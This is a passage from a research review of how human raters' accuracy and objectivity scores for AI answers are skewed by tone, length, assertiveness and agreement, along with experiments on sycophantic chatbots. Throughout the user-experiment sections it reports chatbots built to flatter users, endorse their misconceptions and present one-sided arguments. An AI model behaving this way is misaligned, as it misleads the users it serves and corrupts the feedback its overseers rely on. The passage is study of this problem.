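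Looking only at winning answers can also distort correlations. Suppose that accuracy and warmth are uncorrelated across all answers, and that a user gives them equal weight when she picks the best of four. Among the answers she picks, accuracy and warmth will have a correlation of about −0.34, because an answer that is very strong on one can win without being strong on the other. If warmth also raises her accuracy marks, that effect could offset the negative correlation. An analyst who finds no correlation between warmth and accuracy marks among the winners might therefore be missing a substantial halo effect.

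The HelpSteer datasets avoid this problem because annotators scored every answer on every criterion, but they have no measure of agreement or warmth.

### How much could a correlation of 0.94 hide?

A correlation of 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness scores in HelpSteer2 could arise whether or not annotators favored agreeable answers. Suppose first that they judged correctness perfectly, and that helpfulness followed correctness with just enough scatter to give a correlation of 0.94. Now suppose instead that every annotator inflated the correctness scores of agreeable answers, so that a standard deviation of agreeableness raised the score half as much as a standard deviation of true accuracy. If agreeableness and accuracy are unrelated, agreeableness now accounts for a fifth of the variation in correctness scores. The correlation is still 0.94 as long as helpfulness follows the inflated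 scores as closely as it followed the accurate ones.

A developer could not tell these situations apart from the two marks alone, however many answers she collected. The earlier formula for an inflated correlation has the same ambiguity, but it is worse here because the quality that biases the marks is not recorded in the data.

Switching to a dataset with more promising labels, such as UltraFeedback, would not solve the problem either. Its scores for truthfulness and other qualities come from GPT-4, and Wang and colleagues were reluctant to trust such scores without people checking them. Any correlation between truthfulness and helpfulness in these scores would describe how GPT-4 marks answers, and GPT-4 might merge the two more or less than people do.

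Researchers could use HelpSteer2's existing correctness scores to test for a halo effect. They would take the prompts that contain a false premise, have someone record whether each answer goes along with it, and have experts check the facts independently. They could then check whether annotators scored the agreeing answers higher for correctness than the experts' findings justify. The HelpSteer2 form also included a question about how confident annotators were in each correctness score, with an option for those who couldn't verify the key claims. If people rely on agreement instead of checking, the inflation should be largest where they were unsure. Some of the inflation would still come from annotators who shared the user's false belief.

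## Experiments with annotators: does a separate accuracy score stay separate?

Experimenters can learn more than correlations reveal by changing something that shouldn't affect an answer's accuracy, then checking whether annotators' accuracy scores change anyway. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports two such experiments. The language models used are now several generations old, but people gave the scores, and in both experiments the factuality scores contained errors that separate scoring should have prevented.

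### Answers to somebody else's question

The first experiment covered 900 texts, some written by four language models and some by people. The prompts asked for summaries of news articles, product descriptions and how-to instructions. Crowdworkers (annotators hired through an online platform) checked each text for ten kinds of error, including factual errors, irrelevance, repetition and self-contradiction, and then gave it an overall score. A second group gave only an overall score, from 1 to 5, based on whatever criteria they thought important.

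Hosking and colleagues mixed in some answers that the same model had written for a different prompt. For example, someone who asks for a description of a kettle might get a description of a lamp. That answer is useless, but what it says about the lamp is still just as true. Annotators correctly marked the swapped answers as irrelevant, and they did not report more repetition or bad formatting in them. But they did report more factual errors and more self-contradiction.

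The researchers had warned annotators about almost exactly this case, telling them to judge factuality regardless of the request. Their example was a correct but irrelevant answer, which should pass on both factuality and contradiction. Like Thorndike's officers, the annotators failed to keep the qualities apart despite clear instructions.

Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators formed a quick opinion of each answer and then expected a bad one to contain errors. The factuality marks could also have another explanation. An annotator given a news article will tend to check a summary against it, and a summary of a different article will fail that check even if it is true. This doesn't explain the contradiction marks, because whether a text contradicts itself doesn't depend on the prompt. The contradiction marks are therefore better evidence of a halo effect. Swapped answers are an extreme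 case, though. Annotators rated them below the answer beside them more than 97 per cent of the time, and a curt tone would rarely make annotators dislike an answer that much.

For almost every kind of error, the error marks correlated more strongly with the same annotators' overall scores than with the second group's. Hosking and colleagues attribute this to priming, meaning that annotators who had just looked for errors gave them more weight in the overall score. A halo effect would produce the same pattern, because someone who dislikes an answer would find more errors in it and also score it lower.

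### Confident answers and missed errors

In the second experiment, five models answered the same kinds of prompt under hidden instructions about style. One instruction was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and the others were to give a cautious, uncertain answer, to use complex language, and to use simple language. Some of the 1,500 answers had no style instruction. One group of crowdworkers scored overall quality, a second checked for errors, and a third scored assertiveness and complexity. Nobody could join more than one group, so the people who checked for errors did not score assertiveness or complexity.

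The style instructions might have changed how many errors the answers really contained. To check this, the researchers examined 300 answers themselves for each kind of error. These are the percentages of answers in which each group found a factual error:

| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

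The researchers found factual errors in assertive answers about twice as often as in cautious ones, partly because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Crowdworkers, however, reported errors in assertive answers less than a third as often as in cautious ones. A developer who had only the crowdworkers' marks would conclude that the assertive answers were more reliable.

The researchers' own figures are rough. They spread 300 answers over five styles, or about 60 for each, so the 12-point gap between cautious and assertive answers has a standard error of about 7. They also knew what they were testing, and they accept that their marks may be somewhat biased. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures. Even if the true error rate were the same in every style, the crowdworkers would have been wrong to report errors in 7.1 per cent of cautious answers and only 2.2 per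 cent of assertive ones. To justify that drop, assertive answers would have to contain errors only a third as often as cautious ones, and the researchers found errors more often in the assertive answers.

A more serious limit is that the instructions changed what the answers said as well as how they said it. One cautious model's answer to a request for a sloe gin recipe disclaimed much knowledge of the subject and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. Refusals rose from 3.5 per cent of answers without a style instruction to 24 per cent with the cautious one. The figures above exclude refusals, although Hosking and colleagues say including them does not significantly change the conclusions. The experiment is weaker than one in which every version makes the same claims, because errors in assertive answers may have been harder to find for reasons unrelated to tone.

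Crowdworkers also had little time to find errors. They earned £0.60 for checking a pair of answers, at a median rate of more than £13 an hour, so the typical annotator spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error (the second experiment dropped three rare kinds). They were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but someone working that fast has a strong incentive to rely on how sure the writer sounds.

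The results for complex language fit this explanation. Assertive and complex answers both received slightly higher quality scores, but crowdworkers reported factual errors almost as often in complex answers (4.4 per cent) as in simple ones (5.1 per cent). If liking an answer improved every mark, complexity should have reduced reported errors more. However, crowdworkers found repetition in only 1.2 per cent of assertive answers, while the researchers found it in 10.5 per cent. A confident tone is no evidence that a text does not repeat itself, so liking the answers may also have affected the marks.

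### From confidence to agreement

Assertiveness is different from agreeableness and warmth. For example, the answer "No. Antibiotics do not work on viruses" is assertive, but it is cold and disagrees with the user. The prompts also asked for summaries, descriptions and instructions, so they generally contained no user opinion for an answer to agree with. The experiment therefore can't show that agreeing with a user raises an answer's accuracy score.

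If the same effect occurred with the answers about antibiotics, it would favour whichever one sounded surer, even if that was the blunt correction, and count against a sympathetic correction that began "I could be wrong, but". An assistant trained to correct people gently might therefore lose marks for accuracy.

An answer's assertiveness affected the marks given by the people who checked its facts, even though other people scored assertiveness and the fact-checkers had no reason to think about it. Presumably this happened because they had to read the answer to check it. The same could happen with warmth.

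Overall quality scores correlated with assertiveness scores at 0.68, even though different people gave the two scores. Hosking and colleagues worry that training on such quality scores makes models sound more assertive than their quality justifies. They found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than a Cohere model at the same quality score. The two models also differed in other ways, so the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

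### Three scales instead of one

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested splitting ratings into separate scores. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 versions, with flaws that they checked and edited by hand. Some versions contained minor factual errors, such as an invented name, and others contained major ones, such as advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day in answer to a question about stress. Others had correct facts but bad spelling or grammar. Every version came in a long form of about 100 words and a short form of about 50.

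Annotators first compared the versions in pairs and chose the better answer or declared a tie. Wu and Aji summarised the choices as Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. A version rated 100 points above another should win about 64 per cent of their comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. Some of the ratings were:

| Version | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 |
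| Several major errors, long | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 |

The crowdworkers preferred a long answer with major errors to a short one without any, but the experts did not. The 20 experts had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, so they were careful readers more than specialists in the topics.

Wu and Aji then replaced the single choice with separate judgements of accuracy, helpfulness and language. They found no significant improvement among crowdworkers. Among the short answers, the correct version scored 963 for accuracy and the version with several major errors scored 955, which means the correct version would win 51 per cent of the time. The two had been 33 points apart when crowdworkers made a single overall choice, so asking specifically about accuracy did not help them notice the errors.

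Length affected their accuracy ratings far more. The long correct version scored 1056, 93 points more than the short correct version. Completeness can't easily justify the difference, because Wu and Aji defined accuracy as factual correctness and logical consistency and put depth under helpfulness. Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its score more than ten times as much as adding major errors to a short one. Another quality clearly affected a separate accuracy score here, although that quality was length, not warmth.

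Separate scales also changed little for the experts, whose accuracy ratings closely matched their earlier overall ratings. Wu and Aji take this as a sign that experts prioritize facts when they judge an answer overall. But the ratings would also match if a single impression shaped both.

GPT-4, which also served as a rater, did improve with separate scales. But it received each criterion in a separate query, whereas people judged all three on one form, so the study can't establish that separate scales work for models but not for people.

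Using a separate accuracy scale can direct raters' attention to errors, but it doesn't help them find those errors. When making a single overall choice, the experts already ranked the long correct version 270 points above the one with major errors, while the crowdworkers ranked it 66 points above. In this study, the choice of raters mattered much more than the number of scales.

### Seven kinds of truthfulness

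Soprano, Roitero and colleagues (2021) make a more optimistic claim about separate scales. In *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness*, a fact-checking study, they report that crowdworkers' judgements of seven aspects of truthfulness capture independent information. The aspects were correctness, neutrality, comprehensibility, precision, completeness, the speaker's trustworthiness and informativeness. Ten people judged each of 180 statements from American and Australian politics that professional fact-checkers had already assessed.

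The procedure required some checking. Before scoring the seven aspects, each person scored the statement's overall truthfulness and had to use a search engine built into the task to find a web page that supported the score. Average scores for overall truthfulness rose with the fact-checkers' ratings, although people also tended to agree with false statements.

Calling the scores "independent" seems too strong. For the American statements, average scores for correctness and overall truthfulness correlated at 0.86. Other aspects, such as comprehensibility and precision, were less closely related to overall truthfulness, so they weren't just copies of one score, but this doesn't rule out a halo effect.

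Soprano and colleagues also report that people gave the same score for all eight questions only 12 per cent of the time, and usually used two or three of the five available scores. They take this variety as further support for independence. But someone who answered the eight questions at random would use about four of the five scores on average, so careless marking would also produce variety.

People may well have scored carelessly, because they hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement was between 0.02 and 0.08, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Even at 0.08, averaging ten people's scores gives a reliability of only about 0.47. The correlation of 0.86 is far above that, so people's errors on correctness and on the overall score were probably linked, as in HelpSteer2. Either general leniency or a halo effect would link them.

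The order of the questions may have encouraged this. People spent an average of 85 seconds on overall truthfulness, including the search, and then only a few seconds on each of the other aspects. Soprano and colleagues suggest that people had already thought about the other aspects while deciding on the overall score. If so, they scored those aspects after forming a general impression, which could easily have affected the scores. A developer who wants an independent accuracy score should probably ask for it before any overall score.

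### One rater for each criterion

Essay marking allows a cleaner comparison, because researchers can give the same texts to raters who score one criterion and to raters who score them all. Lai, Wolfe and Vickers (2012), in *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring*, give detailed figures for the design described earlier. Each group had 40 trained raters, and two of them scored each of 2,000 essays by school pupils. The criteria were the development of ideas, organisation, voice and conventions such as grammar. The scores correlated as follows:

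| Pair of criteria | A separate group for each criterion | One group scoring all four |
|---|---|---|
| Development and organisation | .56 | .73 |
| Development and voice | .59 | .71 |
| Organisation and voice | .63 | .75 |
| Development and conventions | .42 | .55 |
| Organisation and conventions | .52 | .65 |
| Voice and conventions | .50 | .62 |

Every correlation is higher in the second column, where the same people scored everything. Using separate raters lowered the average correlation from .67 to .54, or by about a fifth. Random error can't explain the difference, because the raters who scored everything agreed with one another slightly less, which should have weakened their correlations.

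Lai and colleagues did not assign raters to groups at random, and the groups differed in age. In the group that scored all four criteria, 60 per cent were aged 60 or over, compared with 15 per cent of those who scored only development. However, all the raters passed the same qualifying standard, and the groups' scores matched expert scores similarly well during qualification.

Some of the remaining correlation of .54 must be true halo, since a pupil who organises an essay well probably also develops ideas well. But separate raters may still share some illusory halo. Lai and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the scores and found a component common to the separate raters' scores that the four criteria did not explain. It correlated at .91 with the corresponding component for the group that marked all four criteria. They found this odd and called for research on whether other features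 of an essay affect a rater who scores only one criterion. The assertiveness experiment suggests that other features can affect such a rater.

Estimates of halo also depend heavily on how they are calculated. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports the halo left in human essay marks after a statistical adjustment. For the same raters, it was between .00 and .26 when the adjustment used only human scores, and between .36 and .59 when it also used scores from AI judges. The figure of a fifth therefore applies to the study it came from and isn't a general estimate of what using separate raters achieves.

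### Empathy, labels and medical answers

None of these experiments varied warmth, but some recent work on empathy comes closer. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 people rated advice labelled as human or AI. The label was separate from the real author, so the researchers could compare its effect with that of the text. Advice labelled as human averaged 3.91 for quality, compared with 3.60 for advice labelled as AI. For emotional empathy, meaning how far the writer seemed to share the reader's feelings, the averages were 3.41 and 3.08.

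The label therefore changed two separately scored qualities by about the same amount. Marking an AI down for emotional empathy is reasonable if you think it has no feelings to share, but it is harder to see why the same advice should score lower for quality. These ratings concern quality and empathy, so they don't show whether the label, or the empathy itself, would affect an accuracy score.

*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) describes a study that asked people separately how warm, competent and trustworthy a chatbot was. Competence is the closest of the three to accuracy, but it is a judgement of the chatbot as a whole, and someone who considers a chatbot competent can still notice that one of its answers is wrong.

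The problem could matter a good deal in medicine, where researchers often ask people to rate the correctness of a model's answers. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, sampled 19 papers from leading medical journals and found that 9 used rating scales of this kind to assess factual correctness and completeness. They warn of a halo effect in which people tend to judge text as true because it is easy to understand. A study could then wrongly conclude that a model is as thorough as a doctor. This is a position paper based on research in psychology, and it does not measure the error in those nine studies.

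A medical version of the tone experiment could help separate the two routes. Researchers could ask doctors and people without medical training to score warm and curt answers that make the same claims. If tone affected accuracy scores only among people who couldn't check the claims, that would suggest they had used warmth as evidence.

### What each remedy would prevent

Adding scales, changing raters and removing tone address different causes, so a remedy that works for one may do nothing for another. The last column below covers only the experiments with human raters described in this section:

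| Remedy | What it should reduce | What it leaves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scales on one form | Treating "accuracy" as "overall quality" | Liking, and tone used as evidence | Wu and Aji: no significant gain for crowdworkers |
| Separate passes | Copying from a mark just given | Liking, and tone used as evidence | Not tested here |
| Separate raters | Carry-over between one person's marks | The tone that every rater reads | Lai and colleagues: lower correlations. Hosking and colleagues: assertiveness still affected factuality |
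| Hiding the user's opinion | Credit for siding with the user | Warmth, praise and confidence | Not tested here |
| Neutral rewriting or claim extraction | Liking, and tone used as evidence | The rater's own false beliefs | Proposed by Elangovan and colleagues (claim extraction), not tested here |
| A reference answer | Guesswork and false beliefs | Leniency towards a likeable answer | Not tested here |

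The first three remedies change how people score an answer but not the answer itself. Scoring each criterion in a separate pass, which researchers also do with AI judges, makes it harder to copy a mark from one criterion to the next. But a rater who rereads the answers for accuracy will see the same compliments again. Separate passes also may not be enough because, in the face ratings described earlier, perceived warmth and intelligence rose together even when people scored them in separate passes.

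Hiding the user's opinion, such as the remark about killing the virus, is meant to stop raters from rewarding answers that agree with it. Raters could still reward answers that agree with their own beliefs, and some answers would reveal the user's opinion, for example by beginning "You're right that". Hiding the opinion also suits scoring accuracy better than scoring candour, because a rater can't judge whether an answer dealt honestly with a mistaken belief without knowing what the belief was.

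Claim extraction removes most of the tone. One person lists the factual claims in an answer, and another checks each claim without seeing the original. The flattering answer about the cold becomes "antibiotics kill cold viruses" and "the leftover tablets will cure this cold", without the praise. Neutral rewriting is similar but keeps the answer as continuous text, so an argument is easier to follow but more of the tone may remain.

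Both methods can change the answer's meaning. A hedge is part of a claim, and a careless extractor could turn "antibiotics might help" into "antibiotics will help", or the reverse. The extractor also reads the original tone and may phrase a pleasant answer's claims generously, which would only move the halo effect to an earlier step.

A list of claims also needs a sensible scoring rule, because a simple count would rate an answer with nine harmless truths and one dangerous falsehood as 90 per cent correct. The list isn't enough to judge candour, because it can't include what the answer left out. The answer that only recommended soup would pass every check. The rater would need a second list of what an honest answer had to mention.

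A reference answer helps raters who don't know the facts, which the other remedies barely do. A rater who believes that antibiotics kill viruses can read that they don't and mark the answers accordingly, instead of guessing from their tone or whether they agree with her. But she might still give a charming wrong answer a 3 when it deserves a 1, because she still has to decide how severely to mark the error. For questions without an answer key, someone also has to write the reference, and any mistake in it will count against correct answers.

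These last two remedies should, in principle, work well together, because a checker who sees only extracted claims and a reliable reference can't be swayed by the answer's tone and has little need to guess. Hosking and colleagues suggest training annotators and giving them better incentives, much as Cooper recommended training for managers. Both should help annotators catch errors, but the annotators would still be exposed to the answer's tone.

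The combined method costs more than a form with four scales, and its weak point is the extractor. A developer could test the extraction step by writing a warm and a curt version of each answer, both making the same claims, then giving each extractor one version and comparing their lists. If the warm versions consistently led to more cautious or more defensible claims, tone would still be affecting the accuracy score, even though the person giving that score never saw the original answer.

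## Experiments with users whom the AI agrees with

When users score an AI's answer to them, any agreement in it is aimed at them, and people tend to respond better to flattery of themselves than to flattery of others. Several research teams have had users talk to a chatbot that takes their side and then rate it. Most of the questions were about quality, trust or enjoyment. Few of the experiments asked about accuracy or objectivity, the only questions that bear directly on criterion bleed.

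### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied advice about personal disputes. In one experiment, 804 people each read a post from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Reddit's users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Participants imagined being the poster, then read either GPT-4o's supportive reply or a rewritten version that agreed with Reddit's users. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The model had hidden instructions to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified.

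The supportive version did better on every rating of the AI:

| Rating | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Performance trust (capable, dependable and so on) | +6% | +8% |
| Moral trust (honest, considerate and so on) | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

These figures come from the preprint. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) covers three experiments with 2,405 people and also found that people trusted the sycophantic models. For users' own disputes, quality ratings rose by 0.46 points on a seven-point scale, or about a third of a standard deviation, judging by the confidence interval.

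None of these ratings is an accuracy score. The moral trust scale had six items, including "is truthful", but the researchers combined that item with others such as "is considerate" and "has goodwill", so a user who found the supportive chatbot kinder but no more truthful would still have given it a higher total.

Users also gave these ratings after the chatbot had influenced their view of the dispute. Among people who discussed a conflict of their own, those who talked to the supportive version thought they were more in the right than those who talked to the critical one, by about one point out of seven. In the imagined disputes, the difference was two points. People persuaded by an answer will naturally think it is a good one, even if liking it plays no part.

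### How much agreement do users want?

The comparison chatbot in these experiments told users that they had behaved badly. Users may therefore have rated the agreeing chatbot's quality higher because it supported them, rated the comparison chatbot's lower because it criticized them, or both. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) addresses this by comparing an agreeing AI with a neutral one, which presents several perspectives without taking sides. Some of its studies add a third AI that challenges the user.

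In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as forecasting the stock market or dividing money with someone else. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone, consulted an ordinary chatbot, or consulted one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise arguments that supported the user's leaning than ones that didn't, and the extra instructions increased this gap to 59 points.

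Users rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less keen to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already give users about as much validation as they like. Despite its bias, the ordinary chatbot improved people's decisions in tasks with a correct answer by 0.12 standard deviations compared with deciding alone, so users had reason to find it useful.

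Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found a similar plateau. They gave one small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, four personas. The default persona had no special instructions. The objective persona was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, the soft-sycophantic one to affirm the user before gently raising concerns, and the hard-sycophantic one to defer to the user even against its own knowledge.

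They first tested the personas on TruthfulQA questions, with repeated messages pressing the model to accept an incorrect or alternative answer. Then 200 people each discussed three topics with one persona: content moderation on social media, a four-day working week, and a ban on single-use plastics. After each discussion they rated the chatbot on five-point scales. The last two columns below show each persona's adjusted rating relative to the default:

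| Persona | Accuracy under pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | −0.78 | −0.64 |
| Default | 59.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | −0.07 | −0.17 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.03 | −0.12 |

The users also trusted the objective persona less than the default, by 0.52 points. But the two sycophantic personas scored no higher than the default on any of the three measures. With about fifty people per persona, the study could have missed a difference of a quarter of a point, although estimated satisfaction was slightly lower with the sycophantic personas than with the default. The default persona was also fairly sycophantic, agreeing with users' stated views 72 to 80 per cent of the time on three tests where 50 per cent would be neutral.

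These results suggest that much of the gap in the quarrel experiments came from a penalty for criticism rather than a reward for more support. If so, approval would push an ordinary assistant towards flattery only to a limited extent, but the penalty would still discourage a developer from making the assistant more willing to correct people.

Naveed and Fain call their finding an "accuracy-approval gap", but they measured accuracy and approval in different tasks. No user saw a persona keep or abandon a correct answer. Whether governments should ban single-use plastics is partly a question of values, so a user who trusted the objective persona less was not necessarily misjudging its accuracy. She may also have disliked becoming less sure of her opinion, which happened to users in 13.9 per cent of discussions with the objective persona and 3.6 per cent with the default.

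### Agreement or manner?

The personas differed in tone as well as agreement. The objective one was instructed to skip unnecessary praise and not to soften corrections so much that they became unclear, while the sycophantic ones had to be warm and validating. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of tone and agreement. The objective persona's lower rating for respect may have been accurate, because users may have noticed that it was blunter. The trust ratings are harder to explain this way, because users reported whether they trusted "the information and reasoning" the model provided, and a blunt tone is little evidence about the quality of either.

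Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied the two separately. They had 224 people discuss driverless cars with one of four versions of GPT-4o. Two versions took the user's side once she had given her opinion, and the other two kept presenting arguments for and against. One version of each kind paid compliments, while the other stayed neutral and professional. Users then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, on a seven-point scale:

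| | Took the user's side | Presented both sides |
|---|---|---|
| **Complimentary** | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| **Neutral** | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement seemed less authentic when it came with compliments and more authentic without them. The effect of agreement differed significantly between the complimentary and neutral versions, but not by much (p = 0.033). Based on the published standard errors, the effect within each version is less than twice its uncertainty, so it is unclear whether agreement helped the neutral version or only hurt the complimentary one.

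Authenticity is the closest measure of candour in any of these studies. Users answered questions about whether the chatbot seemed insincere or seemed to be pretending in order to please its users. The versions that took the user's side were instructed to do roughly that. They were to stress the benefits of driverless cars and play down the concerns when talking to a supporter, and to mention only the limitations and risks when talking to a sceptic. A perfect rater would have marked them down for candour in either tone. If the neutral-toned version really did gain from agreeing, users credited a chatbot with candour while it was hiding half the argument.

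Participants' comments suggest how this could happen. One man who had talked to the neutral, agreeing version thought it agreed because he was making good points. But 26 people who had talked to the complimentary, agreeing version said they were sceptical, often because it seemed too agreeable.

Sun and Wang also measured what they call cognitive trust, using word pairs such as "uninformed/informed" and "inexpert/expert". This measure is closer to an accuracy score than most trust scales, but it describes the chatbot rather than any particular statement. The paper reports only indirect effects on cognitive trust, through users' feelings. Agreement made users less irritated, and less irritated users trusted the chatbot more. Compliments made the chatbot seem more like a human presence, which also went with more trust. But the researchers did not assign irritation at random, so some users may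 have been less irritated because they already trusted the chatbot.

Users also rated the complimentary versions of the chatbot as only slightly more warm, friendly and complimentary than the neutral ones (4.97 versus 4.81). The difference had been 0.70 points in an earlier test of the same instructions, so the experiment provides weaker evidence about strong praise than its design suggests.

The imagined disputes offer some support from a different setting. Cheng and colleagues also varied whether the replies sounded like a machine or a close friend. Read in the usual way, their coefficients imply that taking the poster's side raised moral trust by about 0.6 points in the machine-like style and by almost nothing in the friendly one. Willingness to use the AI again rose by about 0.8 points in the machine-like style and 0.3 in the friendly one. An experiment that uses a gushing chatbot could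 therefore underestimate how much plainly worded agreement affects users' ratings. The friendly style made no difference, however, to how far the reply changed people's view of who was in the right.

### Does an agreeing chatbot seem objective?

After the quarrel experiments, participants wrote down their impressions of the AI. Some described the supportive version as "objective", "fair" or free from bias, about as often as others said this of the critical version. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as user confusion. For users' own disputes, though, the instructions had made both chatbots one-sided, one in the user's favour and the other against the user. Some users therefore mistook a chatbot instructed to side with them for an impartial one, but a perfect rater would have called neither version objective, so the similar counts don't show that agreement made the AI seem more objective.

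Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, studied political conversations in three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four topics and four language models. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, they conclude that people show both a preference for sycophantic AI and "blindness" to it. Users who don't notice that a chatbot's answers favor their views would have no reason to lower its objectivity score. This is weaker than a halo effect, because it would leave the score unchanged rather than raise it.

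In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o that treated their actions as justified. One group saw no label, and a second saw a banner stating only that the chatbot was AI. A third group's banner added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A fourth group saw that warning plus a statement that this harms people's relationships and well-being. Afterwards, users rated from 1 to 7 how objective the chatbot's responses had seemed, which is the most direct question about objectivity among these experiments.

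The plain AI label had no detectable effect on any measure. Each of the two explicit warnings lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations, which is a small change. A randomly chosen user who had seen no label would give a higher objectivity score than one who had seen a warning about 53 per cent of the time, ignoring ties. The warnings also lowered willingness to return and both kinds of trust, and the stronger one lowered perceived quality by 0.14 standard deviations. None of the labels changed how understood, validated and cared for users felt.

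Everyone in this experiment used the sycophantic chatbot, so the results cannot show whether agreement had raised the objectivity scores in the first place. They also cannot show that the warnings made users better judges, because the same warning on an honest chatbot might lower its scores just as much. A fairer test would put the warning on both kinds of chatbot and see whether users became better at telling them apart.

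The warnings did not reliably change whether users thought they were in the right, or whether they meant to apologise or make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that labels change perceptions of the AI but not its influence, though the evidence is a little less firm than that. They had decided in advance to count a label as ineffective only if the results ruled out a benefit of 0.15 standard deviations. For users' belief that they were in the right, the confidence intervals for the two explicit warnings extend to benefits of 0.19 and 0.20. Even these benefits would be small compared with the effect of the chatbot's support, which was roughly 0.6 standard deviations in the earlier experiment with users' own disputes.

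Raters who were warned about the halo effect still showed it when judging people. Here the warnings did lower the scores, but users' beliefs about their quarrels changed little. If warnings affected accuracy scores in the same way, a developer might see lower scores for agreeing answers and think the problem was solved, while users still believed those answers.

### When the chatbot agrees with a mistake

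*Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) used factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died, which have correct answers, unlike quarrels and political opinions. Participants guessed, consulted either standard ChatGPT or a version built to agree with them, then gave a final answer. They had to use the chatbot for the first of three questions but could ignore it for the other two. Of the 50 people with standard ChatGPT, 47 used it and followed it throughout, compared with 29 of the 50 with the agreeing version. Self-reported trust rose among users of the standard version and fell among users of the agreeing one.

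Half of each group learned the correct answer after every question. Trust in the agreeing version fell significantly among these people but did not change significantly among those who never learned the answers. The groups were small, so this difference may be due to chance. Among those who never learned the answers, though, 16 people followed the agreeing chatbot throughout, and 15 of them said its responses were neither reliable nor accurate. Twelve of the 16 explicitly blamed its tendency to agree with them.

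These comments are the closest thing to accuracy scores in any of the user experiments, and they count against the idea that agreement makes an answer seem more accurate. But they come from very few people, and Carro describes the chatbot's agreement as highly exaggerated. A user who guesses a month and gets an enthusiastic yes whatever she says has an easy clue that something is wrong.

The agreement was harder to spot in *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 24 students with a basic knowledge of machine learning tried to repair two faulty programs, each with the help of a different chatbot. One chatbot endorsed the students' misconceptions, while the other tended to correct them. On a set of questions containing misconceptions, an AI judge found the correcting chatbot more accurate 68 per cent of the time and the agreeing one 23 per cent. Students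 achieved on average 49 per cent of the possible improvement in the program's performance with the correcting chatbot and 5 per cent with the agreeing one.

Despite this, the students rated the two chatbots as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 71 per cent said they noticed no difference between them. Ratings of the statement "I can rely on the chatbot" should depend heavily on accuracy, so a careful rater who could see the errors would have given the agreeing chatbot a lower mark. With only 24 students, the study might have missed a small difference in ratings, though the gap in the students' results was not small.

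Equal average marks for an agreeable chatbot and an accurate one are hard to interpret, because users' liking for agreement can offset the marks they take off for errors. Suppose users give a correct answer 5 out of 7 and a wrong answer 3, then add b points if the answer agrees with them, and that they start out wrong on 60 per cent of questions. A chatbot that always agrees is right 40 per cent of the time and averages 3.8 + b. A chatbot that is always right agrees with users 40 per cent of the time and averages 5 + 0.4b. The two averages are equal when b is 2.

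With a bonus of one point, the agreeing chatbot scores 4.8 and the accurate one 5.4. Agreement has halved the deserved gap of 1.2 points, but a researcher who saw that users still preferred the accurate chatbot might conclude that agreement hadn't helped. With a bonus of two points, both score 5.8. So the lower trust that Carro found and the equal marks that Bo and colleagues found are both compatible with a substantial halo effect, but also with none. The students may have noticed neither the errors nor the agreement, or they may still have held the misconceptions when they gave their marks, in which case agreeing answers looked correct to them.

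Even a perfect measure of accuracy would not detect some harmful agreement. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule, which was that the numbers had to be even. Those who saw random examples of the rule discovered it 29.5 per cent of the time, nearly five times as often as those who used an unmodified chatbot. The researchers attribute this to the chatbot choosing examples to fit each user's guess. Someone who suspects that the numbers must go up in twos might receive 8, 10, 12, which follows the real rule but doesn't reveal her mistake. Such an answer should score high for accuracy and low for candour, but none of these studies asked users to rate both.

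### What the users were asked

Sorted by what users rated, the results look less contradictory:

| What users rated | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Carro: in comments only, 15 of 16 regular users called the agreeing chatbot unreliable and inaccurate |
| Objectivity | Cheng and colleagues: mentioned about equally for the supportive and critical chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues: slightly lower after an explicit warning |
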